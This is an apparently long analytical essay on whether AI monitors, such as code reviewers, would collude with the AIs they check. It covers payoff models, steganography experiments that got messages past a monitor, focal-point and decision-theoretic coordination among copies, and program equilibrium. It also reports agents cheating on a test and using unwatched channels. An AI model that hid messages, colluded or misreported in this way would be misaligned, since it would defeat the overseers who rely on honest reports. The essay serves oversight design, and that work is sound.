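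A modest reward can get even this AI to report while it's weak. Suppose the prize is worth 10,000 to it and its chance of success is 1%, roughly the upper limit for the early schemers that Redwood Research has in mind. Silence is then worth about 20 to it, so a reward of 25 is enough. At a 10% chance, silence is worth 382, and the company would have to offer about fifteen times as much. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith is most hopeful about rewards for comparatively weak AIs. A superintelligent AI that could easily take over could also take whatever people had offered it.

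People could make failure worse for the AIs instead of making reports more rewarding. In the original example, raising c from 20 to 50 moves the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.67. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists sanctions among the tools that people use against human cartels, and suggests AI versions such as restricting an offender's capabilities. Carlsmith is very wary of deliberately punishing AIs to deter them. He thinks it could wrong beings that may matter morally, and he fears a future in which powerful agents threaten to make each other worse off and then do it. He's more comfortable with withholding a benefit, as someone might stop paying a plumber who tried to steal from them.

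### When the same two AIs meet again

An AI code reviewer chooses whether to report or keep quiet thousands of times, and repetition can make cooperation worthwhile when it wouldn't be in a single encounter. Suppose two AIs review each other's changes, and in each round each one either reports the other or keeps quiet. If both keep quiet, each gains R. If only one reports, it gains T, which is more than R. If both report, each gains P, which is less than R.

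Suppose each AI keeps quiet until the other reports it, and from then on reports the other at every opportunity. An AI that breaks the silence gets T once and P in every later round, while one that keeps it gets R every time. Let δ be how much the next round counts compared with this one. Keeping quiet is at least as good as reporting when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ has to be at least 0.5 for an AI to do at least as well by keeping quiet as by reporting. An impatient AI has a low δ, and so does one that doubts there will be another round. If a perfectly patient AI expects a 60% chance in each round that its developer will replace it, its δ is 0.4 and it does better to report.

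The threat of retaliation keeps both AIs quiet, but an AI that people have switched off can't retaliate. After a successful report, the reporting AI gets a new partner, and the payoff it can expect per round with that partner replaces P in the formula. If that payoff is 2, δ has to be at least 0.67 for silence to remain the better choice. If it's 3, the same as under the old arrangement, δ would have to be 1, so any AI that cares even slightly less about the next round than this one should report.

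Switching off the partner may not remove every reason to keep quiet. Other copies of it could still be running and could find ways to retaliate. If the reviewer has itself approved harmful changes for months, a report also gives people a reason to search the code's history, where they may find those approvals. The longer it stays quiet, the more it has to lose by reporting, so r in effect shrinks. An amnesty for AIs that report misbehaviour in themselves or others, which Carlsmith mentions as an option, would be aimed at this problem.

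Some agents help each other even when they have no later rounds ahead. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another worked together to cheat on a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some agents near the end of their runs took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk and could benefit only the others. One called this "altruistic" in its private reasoning. Nobody had assigned these agents to check each other, and their training may have taught them to collaborate, so they're only loosely comparable to a code reviewer. But the condition on δ assumes that each AI cares only about its own gains, and these agents evidently didn't.

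### Ten reviewers instead of one

If each of ten reviewers on a panel like Drexler's is 90% likely to keep quiet, the chance that all ten do so is about 35% when they decide independently and 90% when they always decide identically. Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. If they decided identically half the time and independently the other half, all ten would keep quiet about 62% of the time. Even reviewers that aren't copies of each other may make correlated decisions, which Carlsmith thinks is plausible for successive generations of AIs and for models from different companies.

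Adding independent reviewers also changes what each of them should do. Suppose there are ten reviewers, and the bid has a 90% chance of succeeding if nobody reports it. If one reviewer expects each of the other nine to keep quiet with probability 0.9, the chance that none of them reports is about 39%. The bid's overall chance is then about 35% if this reviewer also keeps quiet. That's well below the 50% needed to make keeping quiet worthwhile under the original numbers, so this reviewer should report. The others can work this out too, which makes each of them more likely to report and lowers the bid's chances further.

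They would also have to divide the prize among more partners. If ten reviewers and a writer split a prize of 100 equally, each gets about 9. A report earns 10, so a reviewer would do better by reporting even if the bid were certain to succeed.

Copies of one model may escape both problems. A copy can expect the others to decide as it does, so if it keeps quiet, they probably will too, and the bid's chance of success stays close to 90%. Copies that all want the same result also don't need to divide the prize. But each copy might instead want power for itself, a case Carlsmith compares to cloning a psychopathic egoist.

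Wijk and colleagues report that about 95% of the agents in the July incident were instances of one model. The agents' cheating grew into an attack on another company. After one agent made a breakthrough, the share of active agents taking part rose within hours from about 20% to more than 90%. The agents could read each other's messages, so it's hard to tell how much of this came from being copies and how much from following the others. Either way, the 533 agents active at the time didn't decide independently.

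## How two AIs could coordinate, with hidden messages or with none

Even if two AIs would both gain from staying silent about misbehaviour, they need some way to coordinate. An AI that writes code and an AI that reviews it have only the code, the review comments and whatever each can work out about the other, and people may be reading all of it.

### What the two AIs have to settle

To coordinate, one AI has to recognise the other as a possible partner and propose a plan, and the other has to accept. If the plan needs both of them to act at once, they also have to agree on when.

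In code review, two AIs can do much of their coordination without any extra message. If one plants a weakness in the code and the other notices it while reviewing, the weakness serves as a proposal, which the reviewer accepts by approving the change.

A writer AI and a reviewer AI that are both willing to collude would have trouble recognizing each other. The reviewer can't easily tell a planted weakness from an honest mistake, and the writer can't easily tell a willing reviewer from a careless one. Suppose the writer thinks there's a 10% chance that the reviewer would collude, and that an honest reviewer misses 30% of planted weaknesses. If the reviewer approves three in a row, the writer can raise its estimate to about 80%, because an honest reviewer would miss all three only 2.7% of the time. But before planting any, the writer faces an 88% chance that the reviewer will report at least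 one of the three. It would much rather know in advance that the reviewer will collude, for example because the reviewer is a copy of itself.

Accepting a deal takes only one bit of information, a yes or a no. If the reviewer can word a comment in two equally natural ways, its choice between them can signal which. Ten such choices can single out one of 1,024 possibilities, and a page of ordinary prose contains far more than ten. A company that limits how much its AIs write to each other makes it harder for them to negotiate terms, but it can't stop them from accepting a deal. The difficult part for the AIs is reaching a shared understanding of what each choice of wording means.

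### Messages inside ordinary text

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. For example, a spy might write a letter about the weather in which "rain" means "come at once", and a censor who doesn't know the code wouldn't notice the message. Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists.

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) warned that language models might learn a code for hiding information in ordinary text, which would let copies of a model communicate in secret. It proposed testing for this as a dangerous capability. By 2024, researchers had found that models could hide information in ordinary text when told to.

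In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked whether two agents could develop a code without prior agreement while a monitor read all their communication. In a simulated computer security job, one agent worked for a security provider and knew which of four network connections was malicious, but had instructions to keep this confidential. Each round, it wrote an update summarising a public report that didn't contain the answer. A second agent, working for a customer, read the update and chose a connection to block. Both agents then learned whether the choice was correct. The monitor could stop any update that seemed to reveal the secret.

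After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents were right 98.8% of the time across ten games, compared with 25% for a receiver that guesses, and the monitor approved all of the final updates. When the researchers erased the receiver's memory of earlier rounds, it was right only 26% of the time on the same updates. The receiver had learned its sender's habits, whereas the monitor judged each update separately.

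As the sender, GPT-5.6 Terra did almost as well as Sol, but three other models did much worse. Sol was the receiver in every game below, and a blocked update counts as a wrong answer.

| Sender | Receiver correct at the end | Final updates that reached the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
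| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Opus conveyed the secret in three of its ten games. Nearly all of Luna's updates arrived but gave the receiver no information, and the monitor blocked most of Sonnet's updates.

An obvious defence is to have another model reword each message before it arrives. When Dineen and colleagues did this to the final updates of the Sol games, accuracy fell to 45%, still well above chance. In three further games they reworded updates from the first round onwards, and all three pairs learned to communicate anyway, finishing at 75% to 87.5% accuracy, compared with 100% for matched pairs without rewording. Three games is a small sample, but the result suggests that people should test this defence on agents that have had time to adapt to it. Rewording also changed some of the facts in the updates, so a company that used it would get less accurate updates.

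A code writer and its reviewer have similar opportunities over thousands of changes. But the agents in the experiment shared an aim from the start, because the researchers scored them as a team. Two misaligned AIs with different goals would first have to find out that they could gain from each other. Picking one of four connections is also much simpler than agreeing on a plan. And a monitor that could read the whole history might catch more than the one in the experiment did.

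Developers can also look for collusion inside the models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes detectors that read a model's internal activity. These detectors perfectly separated collusion from normal behaviour on the kinds of scheme they were built for, but did substantially worse on unfamiliar ones. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) reports that no organisation can look inside another's models, so a monitor may have only messages, tool use and timing to work from. A developer must therefore choose between a reviewer that is a copy of its own model, which it can inspect, and a competitor's model, which it can't inspect but which is less likely to share the goals of the model under review.

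These methods matter only where somebody is watching the channel. Agents that find an unwatched channel can write to each other directly, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they turned shared infrastructure into message boards.

### Focal points

Two people who have to meet in Paris and can't phone each other may both go to the Eiffel Tower. The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of coordination in 1960. The tower is a *focal point*, an option that several parties pick without talking because each expects the others to pick it. It needn't be better than the alternatives. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people do better because many say 1, 50 or 100. Two AIs that wanted to act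 at the same time could choose the moment in the same way.

Copies of a language model are very good at this. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, put 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, to 301 people and 16 models. Some people simply gave an answer. Others earned a reward if their answer matched a stranger's, and a third group earned one if it differed. The models got the same three versions, with another model as the stranger. This is how often two people, or two copies of one model, gave the same answer:

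| | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Copies of a model often agree without trying because they have the same habits. A model that names one city 80% of the time and another 20% will match its copy in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. But habit doesn't explain why the number 1 made up 5.8% of the models' answers when there was nothing to gain by matching, and 78.8% when there was something to gain. The models had evidently worked out which number another model would expect.

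Different models agreed less often than copies of the same model did. With no reward, two models picked at random from the 16 gave the same answer 36% of the time, which is still more than twice the human rate. So a company that buys its reviewer from another developer makes coordination harder, though probably by less than it hopes.

The models had more trouble when they needed to make different choices, as two AIs would if a plan gave them separate roles. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in smaller models. In the study, copies of 13 models played a range of games once each without communicating, and each copy was told only that the other players were the same model. The scores compared their results with the Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction for players who can't coordinate. In that equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their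 own choice. A score of 0 meant the copies did no better than the equilibrium, and 1 meant they got the best joint result. With two players, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 in the game that rewarded different choices, because both copies kept making the same one.

Larger groups did worse. When Sinishaw and colleagues put four to six copies into two teams and gave each copy three options, nearly every model scored below the baseline in nearly every game. The researchers left Gemini and GPT-5.6 out of the team games because of the cost, so it is still unknown how well the strongest models coordinate in groups.

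More thinking doesn't seem to help much either. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. When one model reasoned for longer, it often produced an elaborate justification and then picked the first option on the list, which didn't help it coordinate because the researchers had shuffled the lists. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on nine coordination problems and also found that neither more capable models nor more reasoning reliably improved results. In one problem, a Gemini agent recognised that any convention would be arbitrary, but still chose one and called it "natural".

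Real AIs will also tend to know different things about their situation. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) describes a focal-point game in which one player may know something the other doesn't. Weaker models often reasoned incoherently about what the other player could know, even when prompted to think about it. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently reasoned well.

These experiments told the models that they had a partner and what would earn a reward. A reviewer that notices a planted weakness has to work out for itself that it's in a coordination game. It has only two main options: approving the work, which stands out because it's routine, and reporting the weakness, which stands out because the developer asked for reports. A company can make reporting stand out more by making reports common and easy.

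### Copies that reason alike

A copy has a more direct way to predict its partner, which is to ask what it would do itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, examine this using the prisoner's dilemma. Two identical AIs play once, can't communicate, and know that they are identical. In a code company, two copies that review each other's work might each have to decide whether to report the other. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, one copy gets:

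| | The other keeps quiet | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| This copy keeps quiet | 2 | 0 |
| This copy reports | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory tells an agent to count only what its choice brings about. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so the agent treats the other's behaviour as fixed. Let p be the chance that the other copy keeps quiet. Then

value of keeping quiet = 2p

value of reporting = 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

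Reporting is better by 1 whatever p is. Both copies therefore report, and each gets 1.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about the world. Each copy therefore expects the other to choose as it does, so that each gets 2 if they keep quiet and 1 if they report. Both keep quiet, without communicating.

Many decision theorists think reporting is rational even against a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, because the copies' choices are logically connected, so one can't report while the other keeps quiet. But they don't accept evidential reasoning in general. In one of their examples, it leads an AI to pay a blackmailer $100 million because paying would be evidence that a company isn't about to have a scandal, even though paying can't affect whether there is one.

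It would therefore help a company to know how its models reason. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 found more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory in more capable models. If that trend continues, more capable models will also be better at colluding with their copies.

Copies that reason this way stay silent only because each does better when both are silent than when both report. If the company raised the payoff when both report from 1 to 2.5, the same evidential reasoning would lead both to report.

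### When the partner isn't an exact copy

Two AIs that run the same model will usually have different instructions and memories, so they won't always decide alike. Let q be the chance that they make the same choice. An agent that reasons evidentially then compares

value of keeping quiet = 2q

value of reporting = q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q

Keeping quiet is better when q is above 75%. At 90%, keeping quiet is worth 1.8 and reporting 1.2, and Soares and Fallenstein also think it prudent to cooperate in that case. At 60%, keeping quiet is worth 1.2 and reporting 1.8. A bigger reward for a copy that reports while the other keeps quiet raises the threshold. If the company paid 10 instead of 3, the threshold would be about 91%.

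Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma once, and gave each a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. Without a score, all the models except the older GPT-4o almost always defected, which is the selfish choice. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Their written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest, because they expected a similar player to choose as they did.

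The other three models varied widely. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%, because it treated the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but it never cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Cooperation also became much harder to achieve with more than two players.

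The models trusted the score far too much. In some runs, they were told that it came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, which doesn't predict how anyone will play. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised this, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. When models judged their similarity to another model from its answers and explanations, they tended to rate it highly, even when the two had answered quite differently. An AI that overrates its similarity to a partner could propose collusion and be reported, which is good for the company. But it could also keep quiet when a more careful reasoner would have reported its partner.

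Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, investigated why models favour their copies. In their simulation, agents earned credits to pay for their running costs, and the researchers shut down any agent whose balance fell below zero. Each agent could give up credits, or its own survival, to benefit another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted shutdown to earn 10,000 credits for an agent described as its "continuation", but almost never for one described as a "fork", even though the descriptions were otherwise identical. A model that cooperated only because it could predict its partner should have treated both agents the same.

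In another version, the researchers told the models they would run the simulation many times and score each model on its average credits. This made it more useful to cooperate with agents whose behaviour the model could predict. Claude Fable 5.1 responded by valuing its copies' credits above those of other agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 became more selfish. So only one of the three models showed signs of the reasoning that would let copies collude without contact. Perrault and Wilder stress that changes in framing could greatly alter the models' behaviour, and that their results may not predict what the same models do elsewhere.

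Models from different developers have less basis for predicting each other's choices. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation rates ranged from 1.5%, for GPT-5 Nano, to 71.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Either model would be badly wrong to assume that the other would decide as it did. But a model's developer was a good predictor of how cooperative it was, so an AI that knew who had made its partner could still make a reasonable guess. The degree of similarity also seems to matter. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) examined all 276 pairs of 23 models and found more cooperation between models whose internal representations were more similar.

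*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that programs able to read each other's code can be designed to cooperate even if they aren't copies of each other.

### Yudkowsky and Drexler on whether clever AIs would all cooperate

When Drexler republished online his argument that collusion is not inevitable, Yudkowsky replied with the standard opposing case. Suppose there are 20 AIs, all much cleverer than the people in charge of them, and all better off cooperating than betraying each other. Yudkowsky thinks it arrogant to expect that people could still get the AIs to betray each other. Each AI could imagine the range of AIs it might be dealing with, estimate how likely they were to cooperate, and cooperate itself if the estimate was high enough. This extends the reasoning of the copies above to AIs that differ from each other.

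He thinks the AIs' goals wouldn't need to be similar, as long as they weren't exact opposites, because the AIs would nearly always have something to gain from cooperating. People couldn't join in because they can't predict the AIs well enough. If people could predict them that well, he adds, they could bargain with a single AI and wouldn't need 20 to check each other.

Drexler answered that this didn't address his proposal. He wanted explicit assumptions, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had also asked for in an earlier discussion of the same question. Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AIs would resist collusion, so a critic who wants to dismiss the whole approach would have to show that every arrangement fails. Drexler wants something like a theorem to show this.

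Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to produce a formal proof. He accepted that some possible set of 20 superintelligent AIs must include one that would betray the rest, but doubted that today's training methods would produce such a set before the world ended. He found it easier to believe that weaker AIs would fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to stop much stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that people could use them for engineering, planning and mock attacks, so that strong defences would already be in place.

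Other participants debated the AIs' incentives. One argued that AIs with random goals have no more reason to side with each other than with people, provided people still have some power. Another replied that two AIs that people might switch off could both prefer to get rid of the people first, then toss a coin for who gets the universe. A third noted that a single honest AI could get all the others shut down.

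Someone also raised the concern that copies of the same AI might well collude, and that nobody knows how to prevent this. Drexler accepted that copies need care, but pointed out that many jobs call for AIs that aren't copies.

Drexler seems right that one bad arrangement doesn't rule out the others. Yudkowsky's argument depends on how well AIs can predict each other. Models in 2026 can do this fairly well in pairs, especially with copies of themselves, but much less well in groups or with unfamiliar models. This fits Drexler's preference for large and varied panels, but it is little evidence about the far more capable AIs Yudkowsky has in mind.

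A participant in a related discussion takes a position between the two. He is convinced that people could make collusion very unlikely, but only with large groups of AIs and careful design. For two AIs without these constraints, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as they become superintelligent. He prefers to give AIs jobs in which colluding would achieve little. For example, they might suggest shortcuts to a conventional program that searches for a solution. A bad suggestion could slow the program down but couldn't make its answer wrong. When an AI reviews code, there is no such program to prevent a wrong result, and the change goes through if the AI approves it.

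## Whether a deal between AIs that distrust each other would hold

An AI that plants a weakness in a company's code can promise the reviewing AI a share of what it gains. But it can't hand over that share until people can no longer stop it, and by then it no longer needs the reviewer. If it is the stronger of the two, it does better by keeping everything, and a reviewer that foresees this has little reason to accept the promise. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one expects the other to gain later by breaking it.

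Companies that don't trust each other can sign a contract and go to court if one of them breaks it. No court would enforce a deal between two AIs to deceive people, so the AIs would need some other reason to believe each other. States have a similar problem, because nobody can force a powerful state to keep a treaty, and political scientists have studied when deals between states fail.

### Why rational rivals sometimes fight

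War is wasteful, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks what stops them.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, can either divide the world's computers between them or fight over all of them. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A fight is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A won't accept less than 0.5, and B won't let A have more than 0.7, so any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 suits both. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and c is what each side loses by fighting, both prefer a deal when

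p − c(A) < A's share < p + c(B)

The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as the combined harm the fight would do to them, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal. This assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Fearon concludes that only three things can make rational parties fight: secrets they have a reason to lie about, commitment problems, and a prize they can't divide.

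He doubts that the last of these matters much, because parties can usually pay each other off, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Computers are easy to divide, and Powell (2006) argues that even when a prize can't be divided, there are some bargains that both sides prefer to war.

Secrets make a deal harder to reach. If both AIs are sure they would win, each expects 0.9 from a fight, and no division can give both that much. Fearon points out that rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds. The AIs could in principle share what they know, but they have reasons to bluff.

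For example, B might have a hidden weapon that cuts A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. With the weapon, B would fight rather than accept less than 0.6 of the prize. Without it, B would settle for 0.3 but still claim to have the weapon, so A learns nothing from the claim. If A offers 0.6, B accepts either way and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when B is bluffing and gets a fight worth 0.2 to A when B isn't. The low offer is better for A on average if it thinks a bluff is more than 40% likely. So A can rationally start a war even though there is a deal both would prefer. B could avoid this by proving that the weapon exists, but A might learn from the proof how to defend against it.

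### When one side is getting stronger

A bargain can also fail even when neither AI has secrets from the other. Suppose A and B are bargaining over ten years' use of the world's computers, and A is improving so fast that in a year it would have a 95% chance of winning a fight. If B fights now, it has a 40% chance of getting all ten years, but it loses one year's use whether or not it wins, so the fight is worth 4 − 1 = 3 years to it.

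If B waits a year, the two will bargain over the remaining nine. A fight would then be worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.9 = 7.65 years to A. A won't settle for less, so B can get at most 1.35. Even if A gives B every computer for the whole first year, B ends up with no more than 2.35 years, which is less than it would expect from attacking immediately.

Both AIs would have preferred a deal giving A six years and B four, since fighting immediately is worth only five years to A. A would promise this, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise a year from now. Fearon argues that this inability to commit, not the growth in power by itself, makes a preventive war rational.

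The speed of the change matters a lot. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.65, a fight over the last nine years would still be worth 2.25 years to B, so A would have to leave B at least that much. A could then prevent an attack by letting B have three quarters of the computers in the first year. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power lead to several kinds of commitment problem, including preventive wars and disputes over territory that would strengthen its owner in the next dispute. An AI's abilities can probably change much faster than the size of an army.

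A weaker AI can tell people about the plan, an option most weaker states lack. That only works while people can still act on the warning, so its bargaining position is strongest before the takeover and may collapse afterwards. This is the main reason to think that the partner's reliability, k in the reviewer's calculation, would be low. But B has to foresee that A will betray it. If B trusts A by mistake, the deal can fail after the takeover, when people have already lost control.

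Two AIs can also cooperate without trusting each other for as long as neither can win alone. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a misaligned American AI called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Agent-4 then allies with Deep-1, the misaligned AI that runs much of the Chinese developer's research, and they mix hundreds of thousands of their instances throughout the developer's work. Each AI's best policy would be to "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power", but neither ever gets that chance.

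An AI that writes code and an AI that reviews it depend on each other in a similar way while people still watch them both. They may take the early steps together even if they distrust each other about what happens afterwards, especially if those steps benefit each of them whatever the other does later.

### Programs that read each other's code

A could solve the commitment problem if it could show B exactly how it would behave. In the 1980s, game theorists began to study computer programs that play games and can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*. Each player hands in a program, and the programs read each other's code and then play a game once. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by handing in a different one.

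In the earlier game, two AIs review each other's work. Each gets 2 if both keep quiet and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player submits a program that keeps quiet if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise reports. Both players get 2. A player that switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then reports. Both keeping quiet is therefore an equilibrium, even though in the ordinary game each player does better by reporting.

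This kind of cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment in the code, is enough to end it. A program could instead simulate the other to see what it does, but if both try this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that gets round both problems. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will keep quiet about it. If it finds one, it keeps quiet too. Otherwise it reports the other program. No program can report FairBot while FairBot keeps quiet, as long as FairBot's rules of proof never prove anything false.

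When two FairBots meet, both keep quiet. This is less obvious, because each keeps quiet only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular, and it seems just as consistent for both to report. They keep quiet because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if any system of arithmetic strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

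Let S be the statement "both programs keep quiet". The argument then goes like this:

1. The code of each FairBot shows that it keeps quiet if there is a proof that the other one does.
2. A proof of S would include a proof about each program. So if S is provable, both programs will find the proof they need, and S will be true.
3. The proof system can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
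4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
5. Both programs find the proof and keep quiet.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of S. So if L is provable, S is provable, and by step 3, S is then true. This conditional is L, so the reasoning above is a proof of L. Since L is provable, S follows.

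Barasz and colleagues show that FairBot cooperates with some programs that aren't copies of it, including versions written in other programming languages and even some that use different rules of proof. They also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but takes advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone.

The outcome depends heavily on what each program tries to prove. Suppose a program keeps quiet unless it can prove that the other will report it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that two such programs report each other, provided both can search through long enough proofs, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The same circular argument now works for the statement "both programs report". When a program with this rule meets one of FairBot's type,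 it keeps quiet and the FairBot-type program reports it.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so later versions of FairBot search only proofs up to a set length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* adapts Löb's result to this limited search, and two such programs cooperate once the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory out as about 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics. Even the limited search takes far too much computation to be practical, so the researchers proved what the programs would do instead of running them.

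### Why this doesn't carry over to neural networks

A language model's code is mostly a short procedure for multiplying billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, and they contain no readable rule such as "keep the deal". Even with a complete copy of A's weights, B might be unable to prove how A would act after a takeover. A's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools. And B would need to know that the weights it saw were the ones running, and that A wouldn't change them later.

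Even ordinary programs are hard to analyse when their author may be hostile. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) calls formal proof about such programs "hopeless in practice". It describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, and the top three ignored the code and played at random.

B could test A instead, but Duclaux and colleagues prove a limit on what tests can do. If each player can change its program's behaviour without changing anything the other player sees, reading each other's programs doesn't help, and the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, in which both report. A could pass every test B can run and still plan to betray B in a situation B can't stage. For example, B can't stage a world in which people have lost control, and that is the situation that matters most for the deal.

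Even partial information about each other can help AIs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues put eight simple programs into a simulated population in which the more successful ones became more common. When the programs could read each other fully, every population ended up cooperating, although mutual reporting was also an equilibrium. When the programs could learn only part of the truth about each other, cooperation generally increased with how much they could learn. The researchers conclude that developers who use AIs to check each other should pay attention to how much the AIs can find out about one another. The programs were tiny and followed explicit rules, so the size of the effect may be quite different for language models.

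### Language models as readers

Perhaps AIs don't need proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs, and there is some evidence of how well the models read those programs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 programs that people had written for a repeated version of the reporting game. They asked models to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Programs that used chance were harder to predict.

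Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other, with ten chances to study the opponent's code and submit a new version. They told some agents to avoid deception, some simply to maximise their score, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. All the agents were built on one model, Kimi K2, so this is only modest evidence that readable code protects against deception.

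Predicting a partner correctly 88% of the time could still be enough for a dangerous deal. In the reviewer's original calculation, if it is 88% sure of its partner instead of certain, the chance of success it needs rises only from 50% to about 54%. But the programs in the prediction test were short, and their writers weren't trying to mislead anyone about what they would do after seizing power.

Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code, for a game in which one player decides whether to share a sum of money or keep it all. A language model read both players' strategies and carried out the decider's. The best strategy shared with anyone who would share with it, while the ones that always shared or always kept everything came last. A model can recognise the same intention in different words, which a test for identical code can't do, but it can also misread a cooperative strategy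 as a hostile one.

Neither experiment solves the commitment problem, because the rules of each one held agents to their strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran whatever program an agent had submitted, and Glass's model applied each strategy as written. A misaligned AI that tells a partner what it intends to do can still do something else.

### A successor that both AIs build

A and B could make a deal without trusting each other by building a third AI, C, and handing everything over to it. If C pursues both of their goals, it has no reason to break the deal, and A and B no longer have the power to break it.

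The usual proposal is to give C a weighted sum of the two goals:

C's goal = w × A's goal + (1 − w) × B's goal

The weight w would reflect bargaining power, perhaps 0.6 in the example above. This doesn't guarantee A 60% of the computers and B 40%. Suppose A wants copies of itself, B wants digits of pi, and each extra computer is worth as much to either of them as the last. A computer that runs copies then adds 0.6 to C's goal, while one that calculates digits adds only 0.4, so C would use every computer for copies and B would get nothing. The split would be 60 to 40 if both goals had diminishing returns, with value growing as the logarithm of the number of computers. Otherwise A and B would do better to build a C that wants to carry out a treaty that specifies the shares.

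In either case, the AIs have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. Each has to know its own goal, which may be a tangle of habits from training. They then have to build a more powerful system that reliably has the goals they chose, and each has to be able to tell if the other has tampered with it. People must have failed at the same task, since A and B are misaligned. An AI that can't yet align a successor can't safely use this solution.

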